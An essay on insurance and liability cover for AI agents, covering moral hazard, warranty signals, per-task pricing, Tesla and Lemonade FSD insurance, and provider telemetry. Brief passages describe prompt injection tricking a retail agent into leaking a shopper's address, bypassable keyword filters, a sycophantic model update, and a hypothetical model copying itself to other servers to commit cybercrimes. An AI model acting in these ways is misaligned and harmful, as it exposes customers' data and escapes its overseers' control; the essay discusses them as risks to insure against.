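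If the insurer cannot see whether a customer takes a precaution, a fully insured customer has no reason to pay for it. Shavell's solution is partial cover. A customer with $60,000 of cover still has $40,000 at stake, so the $1,000 precaution saves it $1,200 on average. Because the insurer expects the customer to take the precaution, it can charge $4,200. With more than about $66,700 of cover, the precaution would save the customer less on average than it cost, so only a customer who particularly disliked risk would pay for it.

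Shavell notes that an insurer can check how careful customers were after an accident, without watching them all the time, and refuse to pay those who took too little care. Microsoft does this under its copyright commitment.

Shavell (1982), in *On Liability and Insurance*, argues against banning liability insurance, even when insurers can't observe care. Without insurance, companies would take more care, but they would also bear risks they would rather pay to avoid. Their victims would be no better off, because the law compensates them in full either way. This argument assumes that victims always sue, that harm is purely financial and that the company can pay. Few of those assumptions hold when a shopper's home address leaks to a stalker. Where a company can't pay, Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that requiring insurance tends to improve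 incentives if insurers can observe care.

### When it does not matter who pays

If the retailer in the worked example could see how carefully the provider had built its agent, the provider would take full care to win the sale, even without a bundle. The retailer would pay up to 60 more for an agent built with full care, and that care would add only 30 to the provider's costs. The retailer would bear the remaining losses and so take full care too, and the gain would be 40. If the provider offered cover instead, it would add the expected claims to its price. The cover would not make the provider any more careful, and its only possible effect on the retailer's care would be to reduce it.

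Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, traces this view to standard economic models in which customers pay less for products they expect to harm them. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, accept part of it. They would give developers, users and intermediaries wide freedom to shift liability among themselves by contract, and they expect such contracts to work better when companies disclose more about their systems.

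The argument fails if buyers cannot judge the risk. A retailer can try an agent for a week, but it can't see how the provider trained the model or what next month's update will change. If it can't tell a careful provider from a careless one, it won't pay extra for care, and the gain falls back to 10. Coverage helps because the provider pays for the losses its carelessness causes, whether or not anyone noticed the carelessness beforehand. This makes bundles more useful to a small shop than to a bank with its own testing team.

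Better information might serve the same purpose as liability cover. According to Trout's review of the research, liability has mixed effects on welfare when companies can prove their safety through disclosure or outside verification. A good reputation can also make up for missing information, though less reliably as competition increases. Competition can strengthen or weaken the incentive to invest in safety. If customers see the products as close substitutes, companies may even spend too much on safety to attract them.

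The argument also fails when the loss falls on strangers, who have no price to negotiate. The author of a copied book buys nothing from the provider or the retailer. Suppose half the losses in the worked example fall on people like this author, who recover nothing. A precaution that prevents $2 of harm then saves the two companies only $1. Even with perfect information and monitoring, they would take half as much care as they should, and the expected loss would be 60 instead of 20.

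A bundle alone cannot fix this, because it only divides losses that the law has already placed on one of the companies. Weil and Arnold similarly argue that a company that doesn't expect to be liable for a harm has no reason to insure against it, and that even if a state made insurance compulsory, the premiums would not reflect the risk.

### Coverage as a signal of quality

Buyers who can't judge an AI agent directly might infer its quality from the provider's willingness to pay for its failures. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains how this could work even for a monopolist that will never deal with its customers again. A buyer with a full warranty doesn't need to know how good the product is. If a seller offers less than full cover at a lower price, the buyer refuses, because only a seller whose product breaks down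 often would profit from the change. In Grossman's model, every seller therefore offers a full warranty.

Suppose an agent that never failed would be worth $60,000 a year to a retailer. A reliable provider's agent causes $2,000 of losses a year, and an unreliable provider's causes $10,000. If both providers cover all losses, each can charge $60,000. After paying claims, the reliable provider keeps $58,000 and the unreliable one $50,000, the same as they would earn if retailers knew how reliable each agent was. The unreliable provider therefore gains nothing by offering the same cover as the reliable one.

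If the promise covers only a tenth of losses and buyers take it as a sign of reliability, they expect to bear $1,800 of losses themselves, so they pay $58,200. The unreliable provider pays claims of $1,000 and keeps $57,200, which is $7,200 more than it would keep if buyers knew it was unreliable. Unreliable providers therefore gain by copying the narrow promise, so it is not evidence that a provider is reliable.

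A broad promise can also be cheap for an unreliable provider to copy if few customers claim on it. In *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, Golding (1982) considers consumers who do not seek redress. If only one retailer in ten claimed, the unreliable provider's full cover would also cost it $1,000. Conditions that customers often fail to meet lower the cost too, and a provider that expects to go bankrupt can promise broad cover without expecting to pay for it. Providers' current indemnities are poor signals of reliability anyway, because they cover copyright and not accuracy.

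Double moral hazard makes the signal harder to interpret. Grossman mostly assumes that buyers cannot affect whether the product fails. Since retailers can, a good provider might limit its cover to keep them careful, and a buyer could mistake this for a lack of confidence. Lutz examines this problem in *Warranties as Signals Under Consumer Moral Hazard*, using a model close to Grossman's. Grossman thought his result would still hold if buyers could be careless, provided the best level of cover were the same for good and bad products. That condition seems unlikely to hold for AI agents, because the best level of cover depends on how much each party's care matters, which will vary between agents.

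Grossman was surprised that people can buy theft insurance, but not from the company that sells the burglar alarm. He thought it important for the seller to provide the cover, because the terms then vary with the quality of the product. An outside insurer can do the same only if it knows which products are better and charges accordingly. Ge and Zhu are more hopeful, and suggest that insurance could act as a certificate for high-quality AI. But in their model the insurer observes only the resulting losses, not the developer's effort, so the certificate would come late for a new product.

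### Negligence and strict liability

The law also affects how much care each party takes. In the worked example, strict liability without conditions has the same effect as full cover, a gain of 30, because the provider pays however careful it was. Negligence, which makes the provider pay only if it was careless, can produce a larger gain. Suppose courts require full care from the provider. Meeting that standard costs it 30, while falling short would cost it at least 50 in precautions and damages, so it meets the standard. The retailer then bears the remaining losses and also takes full care. The gain is 40, with no bundle and no monitoring by the provider.

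This result depends on courts knowing what full care is and whether the provider took it. If the model is opaque, the retailer may be unable to prove that the provider took too little care. If the provider knows this, it takes no care and the gain drops to 10. Full cover with conditions reaches 40 by having someone check the retailer's care instead of the provider's. A provider can check whether a customer left a filter on far more easily than a customer can check how the provider trained its model. This may be the best economic argument for bundling, although such cover also gives the provider a reason to watch its customers.

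A negligence rule also changes why companies buy insurance. In Shavell's example, a company that wanted to skip the $1,000 precaution would have to pay $10,000 for cover, so it would take the precaution. Lando notes in *Two advantages of the negligence rule* that under ideal conditions a company can avoid liability through due care and needs no insurance. Companies buy it anyway because, as Shavell explains, courts make mistakes and employers can't fully control their staff. Providers have a similar problem with their models, which sometimes produce bad output despite careful testing.

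Negligence and strict liability also differ in how they reward new safety measures. Trout argues that courts in practice judge negligence by comparing a company with its industry, so a provider that already matches its rivals gains little legal protection from doing better. An insurer that covered the whole industry might even lose money by funding safety research, since a higher standard would make more of its customers negligent. Under strict liability, every accident prevented saves money. There is also less to argue about in court, so insurers have more reason to prevent harm and less reason to help customers hide evidence of it. Strict liability also affects how much providers let their AI be used, because even a careful provider pays for the harm from each additional use. Metered premiums are meant to reproduce this effect.

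### When insurance reduces harm overall

Trout, who works for an AI insurer, proposes that insurance makes an industry safer when the insurer's efforts to reduce losses outweigh the moral hazard that coverage creates. He calls this a net regulatory effect, and the opposite case, in which harm increases, a net hazard effect. Insurers can reduce losses by inspecting customers, charging riskier ones more, refusing to cover bad practices or paying for safety research.

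An uninsured company that faces liability would already take the right amount of care if it were rational, well informed and able to pay for any harm. Insurance can therefore reduce harm only where something has distorted the company's incentives. For example, the company might be racing rivals for market share, expecting a government bailout, or neglecting safety research because competitors would share the benefits.

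Trout sorts accidents by their size and by who suffers them. His examples from AI include the following.

| | Customers harmed | Outsiders harmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small and frequent | A user follows a model's bad advice and suffers a minor loss | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted material |
| Rare, over $100 million | A coding agent adds a bug that shuts down a major technology platform | A model under test copies itself to other servers and commits serious cybercrimes |

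Trout expects insurance to do least for small accidents that harm customers. Those customers can complain or switch to a rival, so the company already has reasons to take care, and both moral hazard and the insurer's efforts matter less. Insurance could do most for catastrophes that harm outsiders, who can't put pressure on the company by taking their business elsewhere. Companies also tend to neglect disasters they have never experienced, and managers may expect to leave before one happens. Insurers have more reason to think about such events. For instance, EU rules require them to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. But Trout concedes that insurers have failed badly at pricing risks nobody had thought of.

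Trout sees the most potential in covering catastrophes, where bundles currently offer little. The retailer's false refunds are small losses to a customer, copyright indemnities cover small losses to outsiders, and insurers usually exclude catastrophes. Trout doubts that the market will correct this on its own. He proposes that governments require a few leading developers to carry roughly $2 billion or more of cover for specific catastrophic risks, and that the cover come from outside their own captive insurers.

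His framework does not apply directly to bundles, because he considers only accidents that the injurer alone can prevent. Including the retailer's care can reverse his conclusion. In the worked example, moving from no bundle to full cover reduces the harm prevented by the retailer's care by 10 and increases the harm prevented by the provider's care by 30. If those numbers were swapped, the same move would increase total harm.

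Unlike Trout's insurers, a provider that covers its own customers can fix the model itself. But the provider also wants to win the market, whereas an insurer that covers several AI companies doesn't mind which of them wins. If releasing a model early would add $50 million in profit and $5 million in claims, the provider will probably do it.

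## Charging for coverage by the amount of use

A provider that pays for its customers' losses can charge a fixed annual premium or add a small charge to each task. The two may raise the same amount of money, but they lead customers to use different amounts of AI. Under a fixed premium, one more task adds nothing to a retailer's insurance bill, however risky it is. With a charge per task, the retailer pays for the extra risk each time, so it will stop giving its AI agent jobs that are barely worth doing.

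*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) makes this argument about drivers. If the law makes drivers pay for accidents only when they are careless, they take care and never pay, although careful drivers still hit some pedestrians. Because the remaining risk costs them nothing, they will go for a drive "on a mere whim". If they had to pay for every accident, they would drive carefully and also make fewer trips. The same is true of businesses. Taxi drivers who pay for every accident raise their fares to cover the cost, so passengers take fewer rides. A charge per AI task would reduce use in the same way.

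The problem is slightly different when the losses fall on customers themselves. Diners who underestimate the risk of food poisoning eat out too often, unless restaurants pay for the illness and include its expected cost in the bill. Diners then don't need to know the risk, because the price already includes it. This is useful for AI, since a retailer may have little idea how often its agent fails. But Shavell limits the result to harm that money can fully compensate.

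Trout thinks insurers can more easily correct how much their customers do than how carefully they do it, because care is harder to assess. Insurers can easily count tasks, but knowing how much risk each task carries is much harder.

### A flat premium and a charge per task

This original example uses invented numbers. A retailer has 100,000 tasks a year that it could give its agent. Their values to the retailer are spread evenly between $0.80 and $2.80, so there are 50,000 tasks per dollar of that range. Each task costs $1.00 to run and causes $0.40 of expected harm, which the coverage pays for in full.

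With a flat premium, the retailer runs all 90,000 tasks worth more than $1.00. These tasks cause $36,000 of expected harm, so the premium must be at least that much. If the provider instead charges $0.40 per task, the retailer runs only the 70,000 tasks worth more than $1.40.

The 20,000 tasks that the retailer drops were worth between $1.00 and $1.40 each, or $1.20 on average. Each had a full cost of $1.40, including harm, so dropping them saves an average of $0.20 per task, or $4,000 in total. Expected harm falls by $8,000, from $36,000 to $28,000, but the retailer also gives up $4,000 of benefit from those tasks.

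An uninsured retailer that knew the risk would also stop at 70,000 tasks, because it would count the $0.40 of expected harm per task as its own cost. If it thought the expected harm was only $0.10, it would run 85,000. An insured retailer charged $0.40 per task would stop at 70,000 whatever it believed about the risk. An annual premium based on the previous year's use has some of the same effect, but only if the retailer thinks ahead to its renewal.

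### When tasks differ in risk

Now suppose that half the possible tasks only read information, such as looking up a delivery date, and cause $0.05 of expected harm each. The other half take actions, such as issuing a refund, and cause $0.75 each. The average expected harm is still $0.40, and each half has the same spread of values as before.

A charge of $0.40 on every task still raises enough to pay the claims, but it is eight times what it should be for reading tasks and just over half what it should be for actions. At that rate, the retailer runs 35,000 tasks of each kind. If it paid $0.05 per reading task and $0.75 per action, it would run 43,750 reading tasks and 26,250 actions.

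| Pricing | Read-only tasks | Tasks that act | Expected harm | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat premium | 45,000 | 45,000 | $36,000 | $45,000 |
| $0.40 for every task | 35,000 | 35,000 | $28,000 | $49,000 |
| $0.05 to read, $0.75 to act | 43,750 | 26,250 | $21,875 | $52,063 |

The last two rows both total 70,000 tasks, so someone tracking only the volume of use would see no difference between them. The extra benefit of about $3,063 and the further $6,125 reduction in harm come entirely from changing which tasks the agent does.

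The single price also discourages safer customers. A business whose agent only reads would pay $0.40 for $0.05 of risk, so it would probably decline the coverage. The remaining customers would have riskier agents, so the provider would have to raise the price, which would drive out more of the safer ones.

Charging by the token, the small unit of text in which providers usually bill, could be worse still. An agent that summarizes a long contract uses far more tokens than one that sends a short payment instruction, but the payment may be much more dangerous. A token charge also makes precautions more expensive. If the retailer has a second model check each refund before it goes out, the tokens used for the check would raise its premium.

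### The premium formula

Trout and colleagues give a formula for pricing the risk of an AI agent:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident. Data on AI claims are scarce, but an insurer can estimate severity from similar incidents that didn't involve AI. For example, a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does so. For the worst cases, insurers can use red teaming, in which testers attack a system to see how much damage they can make it do. If the testers can't get an AI agent to release customer records or send unauthorized payments, the insurer has some reason to expect smaller losses.

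Probability is how often an incident happens per unit of use. Insurers would normally estimate it from tables of past claims. Trout and colleagues propose using performance evaluations instead, which simulate ordinary use and count the failures. Two agents built on the same model can fail at very different rates, depending on their instructions and safeguards, and an industry average would hide the difference. Past claims may also involve models that customers no longer use. However, simulations can only include situations their designers thought of.

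Exposure is the amount of use, which a meter would measure. Trout and colleagues compare the meter to the devices that record how company vehicles are driven, because it would collect data without any work by the customer. If providers shared their usage data with insurers, light users would stop subsidizing heavy ones, and coverage would become affordable for small deployments that a flat price would exclude. However, the insurer would depend on the provider for its most basic measurement, and the provider has its own interest in how customers use the model.

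The remaining terms adjust this expected loss. The term for system specifications lowers the premium for systems with good safeguards. Some defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, only check for suspicious wording, and a clever attacker can get past them. Others, such as CaMeL, guarantee some protection by keeping the agent's instructions separate from the data it handles. Trout and colleagues want premiums to reflect this difference. They point out that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and that premiums for nuclear plants have varied by up to about 40% depending on what safety engineers found.

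The sector term raises the price where mistakes are expensive, so an agent at a bank would cost more to cover than the same agent managing a shop's stock. The accumulation loading pays for correlated losses. Trout and colleagues think this risk is low now, or manageable through exclusions, but expect it to grow quickly. Dividing by one minus the profit margin makes profit a fixed share of the premium. The formula has no separate term for the insurer's operating costs.

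For example, suppose a false refund promise costs the retailer $100 and happens in one in 250 conversations. The expected harm is $0.40 per conversation, or $28,000 for 70,000 conversations. If good safeguards earn a 20% discount, retail has a neutral sector rating of 1, and the accumulation loading is 1.25, the discount and the loading cancel out, leaving $28,000. With a 10% profit margin, the premium is about $31,100, or $0.44 per conversation.

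A real agent can fail in many ways, so an insurer would have to work out how likely and how severe failures are for each kind of task, then add up the results. Otherwise it would repeat the mistake of charging $0.40 for everything. A provider's meter can easily count calls, but the insurer would need more detailed data, including which tools the agent used, to separate risky calls from harmless ones.

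### The provider's interest in more use

A provider earns more when its customers use more AI, but if it covers their losses, it also takes on more risk. How it resolves this conflict depends on how it charges for the coverage.

Suppose that $0.30 of the $1.00 the retailer pays to run each task is profit for the provider. If coverage has a flat price, each additional task earns the provider $0.30 but adds $0.40 of expected claims. The provider loses $0.10 per additional task, so it has a reason to limit the retailer's use. If it instead charges $0.40 per task for coverage, the premium covers the expected claims and the provider keeps its $0.30. It then wants the retailer to run as many tasks as possible, while the retailer has a reason to limit its use because each task adds to its premium. If the profit were $0.50 per task, the provider would want more use under either arrangement.

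The metered provider would still gain by making its model safer. If it reduced the expected harm to $0.30 a task and kept charging $0.40, it would earn an extra $7,000 on 70,000 tasks. Competition might eventually force it to pass the saving on, but lower prices would help it win customers.

The provider's profit also weakens the case for metering. The earlier calculation treated the whole $1.00 as the cost of running a task. If $0.30 of it is profit, the true cost including harm is only $1.10. The 20,000 dropped tasks were worth $1.20 on average, so dropping them would lose $2,000 overall instead of saving $4,000. A price well above cost already discourages use, and adding the full expected harm can discourage it too much. A charge per task therefore makes most sense where competition keeps the price of access close to its cost.

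### Paying for outcomes and money-back guarantees

Some vendors charge for results instead of use. In 2023 Intercom, a customer-service software company, priced its AI agent, Fin, at $0.99 for each customer question it resolved. The buyer pays nothing for a failed attempt, which gives the vendor a good reason to raise the share of questions its agent resolves.

This is not the same as covering losses. When the retailer's agent promises a refund the retailer never offered, the shopper leaves satisfied, and the conversation may well count as resolved. The vendor would then collect $0.99 for a mistake that costs the retailer $100. Even if the vendor gave up its fee each time, it would lose only about 1% of what the retailer lost, so its incentive to prevent false refunds would be weak.

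Outcome pricing may also increase risky use. If failed attempts are free, the retailer might as well send every question to the agent, including the complicated complaints it handles worst. The vendor pays to run the failed attempts, but the retailer and its shoppers bear any damage from those attempts.

A money-back guarantee has a similar limit, because it returns at most what the buyer paid. A retailer that pays $60,000 a year and loses $500,000 to false promises would get back 12% of its loss, the same as under the usual liability cap, although it might not have to prove a breach of contract. Guarantees are better suited to failures that are obvious and cost the buyer little, such as an agent answering too few questions. For such failures, a guarantee may also signal quality.

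### What per-mile car insurance suggests

Car insurers have charged by use, usually by the mile, for much longer than AI companies have. In *Pay-As-You-Drive Auto Insurance*, Bordoff and Noel (2008) estimated that driving would fall by 8% if all US motorists paid for insurance by the mile. They put the benefit to society at $50 to $60 billion a year and expected almost two-thirds of households to pay less, because a minority of drivers accounts for a large share of the miles.

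These figures are forecasts based on how drivers respond to fuel prices, not measurements from a country that switched to per-mile insurance. Data from per-mile policies would also be hard to interpret, since people who drive little have the most to gain from choosing one. Still, the direction of the effect is fairly certain. It might well be stronger for AI, because a business can program its software to skip any task that isn't worth the charge, while commuters have few ways to avoid the trip to work.

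A driver who turns off driving software usually still makes the trip, and a retailer that stops using an AI agent may give the work to an employee, who also makes mistakes. If the employee caused $0.60 of expected harm per task and the agent $0.40, charging only for the agent's tasks would shift some work to the employee, who is riskier. In that case, the retailer should instead get a discount for using the agent. Tesla and the insurer Lemonade both offer discounts of this kind, on the assumption that a car driven by Tesla's software is safer than one driven by a person.

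### Tesla as car maker and insurer

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla recalculates the premium for its Real-Time Insurance every month. Driving more miles raises the premium, and a higher Safety Score or a larger share of miles on FSD lowers it. Tesla does not offer this pricing in California, where its policy does not use the Safety Score.

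According to Tesla's *Safety Score*, the car records hard braking, speeding, late-night driving and other habits while a person drives, and a formula uses them to predict the number of collisions per million miles. A driver with no penalties has a predicted rate of 0.33 and a score of 100. A predicted rate of 0.50 gives a score of 90, which Tesla assumes for new customers.

Version 3.0 of the score, which Tesla introduced in April 2026, assigns a fixed 100 to every mile driven on FSD instead of calculating a score with the formula. Tesla North's *Tesla Insurance Update* (2026) reports that this version applied at first to new policies in six states, including Texas and Arizona. Tesla averages the scores for FSD and manual driving, weighted by distance. Someone who scores 70 at the wheel but uses FSD for 80% of their miles gets 94 (80% of 100 plus 20% of 70). A careful driver who scores 90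 and never uses FSD keeps the 90 and looks like the worse risk. That ranking could be correct, but only if FSD is as safe as a driver with no penalties.

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for Insurance* describes a second benefit, a discount of up to 10% on certain coverages. Both benefits reward customers for using a product that Tesla sells separately. If FSD is riskier than the score implies, Tesla's insurers will pay for the extra crashes, but Tesla may accept some losses on insurance if lower premiums help it sell cars and software.

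S&P Global (2026) reports that Tesla's insurance carriers had a direct loss ratio of 100.4% in 2025. The loss ratio is the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims, so claims alone used up all the premiums before any other expenses.

| Insurer | States | Loss ratio, 2024 | Loss ratio, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla Insurance Co. | California, Illinois | 116.8% | 115.6% |
| Tesla General Insurance | Arizona, Nevada, Oregon, Virginia | 105.1% | 76.4% |
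| Tesla Property & Casualty | Texas and six others | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| All Tesla carriers | | 103.3% | 100.4% |
| US private car insurance | | 66.1% | 61.5% |

Tesla's results are worst at the carrier that writes its business in California, where it can't price by driving behavior. The other two carriers had underwriting gains of $33.8 million and $7.7 million, according to Coverager's *Tesla’s licensed carriers report 2025 results*. This comparison is weak evidence that the Safety Score improved results. Tesla's premiums in California grew almost sevenfold in 2025, largely because it took over policies that another insurer had written, and the state differs in other ways too. Tesla was also already using the score in Texas in 2023, when the loss ratio at Tesla Property & Casualty was 115.3%, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Premiums Soared in 2025 With Loss Ratios Worse Than Industry*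 (2026). Version 3.0 of the score can't explain the 2025 results because it came out the following year.

Tesla's insurance business reported a net loss of $182.7 million for 2025, so owning the car's data has not yet made it profitable. Its high loss ratios don't prove that Teslas crash often, because the cars are expensive to repair and Tesla may charge too little for coverage.

Regulators have also objected to how Tesla handles claims, which suggests that a company good at collecting data may still be slow to pay. Insurance Journal reports that California's insurance department threatened in 2025 to suspend the license of Tesla Insurance Co. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Commissioner's Order* (2026) concerns late payments, for which Tesla said it had paid affected customers about $117,000 in interest.

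### Lemonade's half-price miles

Lemonade, an insurer that Tesla does not own, began offering about 50% off the per-mile rate for FSD miles in Arizona in January 2026 and in Oregon in February, according to Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026). It added Colorado in June (Recamara, 2026, *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado*) and extended the discount to Teslas with an older computer in October (Lemonade, 2026). With the owner's permission, Lemonade uses Tesla's data service to identify which miles the car drove on FSD.

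NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026* describes a per-mile policy as a base rate plus a few cents per mile. At an illustrative 6 cents a mile, someone who drives 1,000 miles in a month, 600 of them on FSD, would pay $42 for mileage instead of $60. The driver also pays the base rate, so the total bill falls by less than 30%.

Lemonade justifies its half-price discount with Tesla's figures, which show 52% fewer crashes on FSD overall, but only 14% fewer on highways, against 63% fewer elsewhere. If these figures are right, the discount is far too large for highway miles and too small for city miles. This is the same mispricing as a single charge for reading and acting, and it gives the largest unearned discount to people who use FSD mostly on long highway trips. Lemonade's marketing piece *Every mile your Tesla drives itself is twice as safe* also repeats a Tesla claim of "7x fewer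 major collisions", a reduction of about 86%, but Lemonade's prices don't reflect a reduction that large.

Lemonade has a stronger reason than Tesla to get the discount right. Its president, Shai Wininger, said the agreement involved no payments between the two companies, according to ProgramBusiness' *Lemonade Announces Rate Cuts for Tesla Drivers Using Full Self-Driving Software*. Lemonade therefore earns nothing from selling cars or software, and it loses money if FSD miles are riskier than it assumed. It might still accept early losses to attract Tesla owners. Cueto (2026), in *Lemonade posts premium growth but still losing money*, reports that premiums had grown 34% to $1.55 billion by the third quarter of 2026 and that the loss ratio was rising, but these figures don't show whether Lemonade is doing this because they cover the whole company, which also insures homes and pets.

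### How safe the software is

Both discounts depend on Tesla's safety statistics, which independent researchers mostly reject. Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's methods, and 10 called the results misleading marketing, according to Carrier Management (2026). In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman concludes that none of the headline claims stand up to scrutiny. Tesla also gave its statistics to Swedish and Dutch regulators while seeking approval for FSD (Reuters, *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*, 2026).

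In a letter, US senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal set out the main problems, drawing largely on the Reuters investigation (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag opened, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, which include many milder ones. It also compared its cars with the average car on US roads, which is much older and has fewer safety features. It attributed a crash to FSD only if the software was on within the last five seconds before it, whereas the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. A driver who grabs the wheel from a failing system could therefore crash too late for Tesla to attribute the crash to FSD. If a crash destroys the car's transmitter, Tesla may never receive the data.

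All of these choices would make FSD look safer than it is, though none of them shows that it is more dangerous than a human driver. Tesla has since claimed 5.2 times fewer collisions with FSD than in manual driving, over 65 million kilometers in five European countries (Thai, 2026, *Tesla Says FSD Supervised Is 5.2x Safer Than Manual Driving in EU*), but this is again its own count. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, had access to claims data and found no reduction from advanced driver assistance, according to its president in Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024). The software has changed a lot since then, so that finding may be out of date.

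The best independent evidence is about a different product, Waymo's driverless taxis. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same four cities, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there were few data, the rate was 4% higher than for people. An insurer couldn't safely apply this result to a city that Waymo had not yet entered, let alone to FSD, where bored drivers may stop paying attention to the road.

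IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish how far their cars drive. AI incident databases also list failures without recording how many tasks the systems completed, so an insurer can't use them to set a charge per task unless providers release their usage figures.

### Makers that pay for crashes

FSD drivers remain responsible for the car, and the discounts only change what they pay for ordinary insurance. A few manufacturers have promised to pay for damage their software causes. Mercedes-Benz said in 2022 that it would accept responsibility for crashes its Drive Pilot system caused. Drive Pilot is a Level 3 system, meaning the driver can look away until the car signals them to take over. At its launch in Germany, it worked only in slow traffic on certain highways. In July 2025, the Chinese car maker BYD promised to pay for accidents in China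 during automated parking. Owners could claim from BYD's service department instead of their insurer, so an accident would not raise their premiums.

Neither company announced a charge for each use. They limited their exposure through what the software could do: Drive Pilot switched off outside its permitted conditions, and a parking car moves slowly. The driver's care also matters less in these situations than with FSD, so full coverage discourages few precautions. The makers' promises of coverage are not evidence of safety, but they give the makers a direct financial reason to fix faults.

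An AI provider could start the same way, by covering tasks that the agent completes on its own and whose cost has a natural limit, such as refunds below $50. It would need technical controls to enforce that limit on each task and to cap the total, because a thousand mistaken refunds of $49 would cost $49,000.

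## Who monitors use, and what data the coverage requires

A limit on an agent, such as a $50 cap on refunds, protects whoever pays the claims only if someone can confirm that the agent kept to it. The party providing coverage needs data to set the policy's terms before it starts and to see whether the risk changes while the agent runs. After a loss, it needs records good enough to reconstruct what happened. The AI provider already holds much of this data, but it also has a financial interest in what the data show.

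### Before coverage starts

Insurers usually begin with a questionnaire. Trout and colleagues would ask whether an agent deals with customers or only with staff, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, and how closely people oversee it. They would also ask who in the company is responsible for AI risk, and whether that person can explain the main safeguards.

One such safeguard, the "rule of two", allows an agent to do at most two of three risky things: read text from untrusted sources, access private data, and send messages outside the company or make important changes inside it. The retailer's agent does all three, because it reads messages from strangers, opens order histories and sends replies. A stranger could therefore trick it into revealing another shopper's address. To follow the rule, the retailer could stop the agent from opening order histories and have ordinary software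 look up orders instead.

Applicants often answer questionnaires wrongly, sometimes on purpose, so Trout and colleagues also want technical tests. Testers can simulate normal use and attacks, and they can deliberately break part of the system, which engineers call chaos testing. For example, they might give the retailer's agent a corrupted price list to see whether it alerts an employee or keeps quoting the wrong prices. Testers need to repeat these tests as models change, and some standards already require tests every quarter. Testers can find more when they have more access, so Trout and colleagues would charge less to applicants who allow it.

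### What a provider could report while the agent runs

Frequent audits cost too much for many small businesses. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to rely increasingly on telemetry from model providers and cloud companies, as some cyber insurers already do. The table applies their list of possible signals to the retailer's agent.

| Signal | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
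| Tool calls and agent traces (step-by-step records of a task) | How often the agent issues refunds or changes records | A mistaken refund can look the same as a correct one |
| Approval steps in the trace | Whether the agent asks an employee before a large refund | The employee may approve everything |
| Filter settings | Whether the retailer has turned off a safeguard | The retailer may run a better filter of its own |
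| Blocked requests | Attempts to misuse the agent | An increase could mean more attacks or a stricter filter |
| Model version | Whether the agent runs on a version with a known fault | A newer version may have undiscovered faults |
| Structure of the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) | Whether the retailer has set clear limits | The agent may not follow them |
| Ratio of input to output text | Whether the agent looks up documents or answers from memory | Many kinds of task have similar ratios |
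| Request volume and rate limits | Fast growth, or an agent stuck in a loop | The retailer may be having a holiday sale |
| How often the retailer replaces its access keys | Its general security habits | Good security doesn't make answers accurate |
| Categories of output | Drift into new uses, such as financial advice | Automatic sorting makes errors |

The model version is especially useful because it shows which customers share a risk. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because many users found it sycophantic. With version data, an insurer could have identified the policyholders exposed that week. Drift matters because it can make the original price wrong. If the retailer launched a store credit card and its agent began advising shoppers about debt, an insurer without telemetry might not find out until renewal.

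None of these signals would directly reveal a false refund promise. Agents often keep running normally while giving plausible but wrong answers. To catch the promise, someone would have to compare what the agent said with the retailer's policy, and the retailer is best placed to do that. Telemetry is therefore better for checking precautions and measuring use than for counting mistakes. There seems to be no published evidence yet on which of these signals predict claims.

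### Provider, insurer and auditor

| Monitor | What it can see | What it can stop | What it gains from finding fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider | All calls to its own model, but little of the customer's other software | It can block a request, suspend a customer or fix the model | It saves money if the customer is at fault and loses money if the model is |
| Insurer | Claims involving several providers, plus any data that customers and providers share | It can raise the price, demand changes or refuse to renew | It may be able to refuse the claim or recover its cost from the provider |
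| Independent auditor | Whatever systems and records the client opens to it | It can withhold a certificate | It protects its reputation but may lose the client |

Only the provider can routinely stop a loss as it happens, but this power could make customers less candid. Anthropic can demand information to check that a customer is following its usage policy, and can suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is breaking the rules. It accepts no liability for losses caused by the suspension. If Anthropic also covered the retailer's losses, the retailer might not voluntarily report a near miss, for fear of losing its agent.

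An insurer can compare claims across providers to see whether one model causes more losses than another. It also loses money when its judgment is wrong, whereas an auditor usually doesn't. By some estimates the UK has more than 500 firms offering AI assurance, but according to Trout and colleagues, few if any are certified by the national accreditation body. They think insurers could raise standards by deciding whose audits to trust. This would give insurers more influence over the auditing market, but it would at least reward auditors whose clients have fewer losses.

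It seems best to split the work among three parties. The provider could supply the signals, the insurer could set the price and conditions, and an auditor could check the provider's reports. Without that check, a provider might rate its own model too generously, as Tesla does in its Safety Score for miles driven on Tesla's software.

### What providers keep now

Providers already keep records of use, mainly to detect abuse. By default, OpenAI logs all use of its API (which lets other software use its models) and keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. The logs may include prompts, responses and the results of automated checks. Customers can keep their content out of these logs if OpenAI approves their request. In February 2025, a Microsoft employee explained on a company forum that Azure OpenAI kept prompts for up to 30 days,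 or not at all for customers with approval for modified monitoring (Singh (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*).

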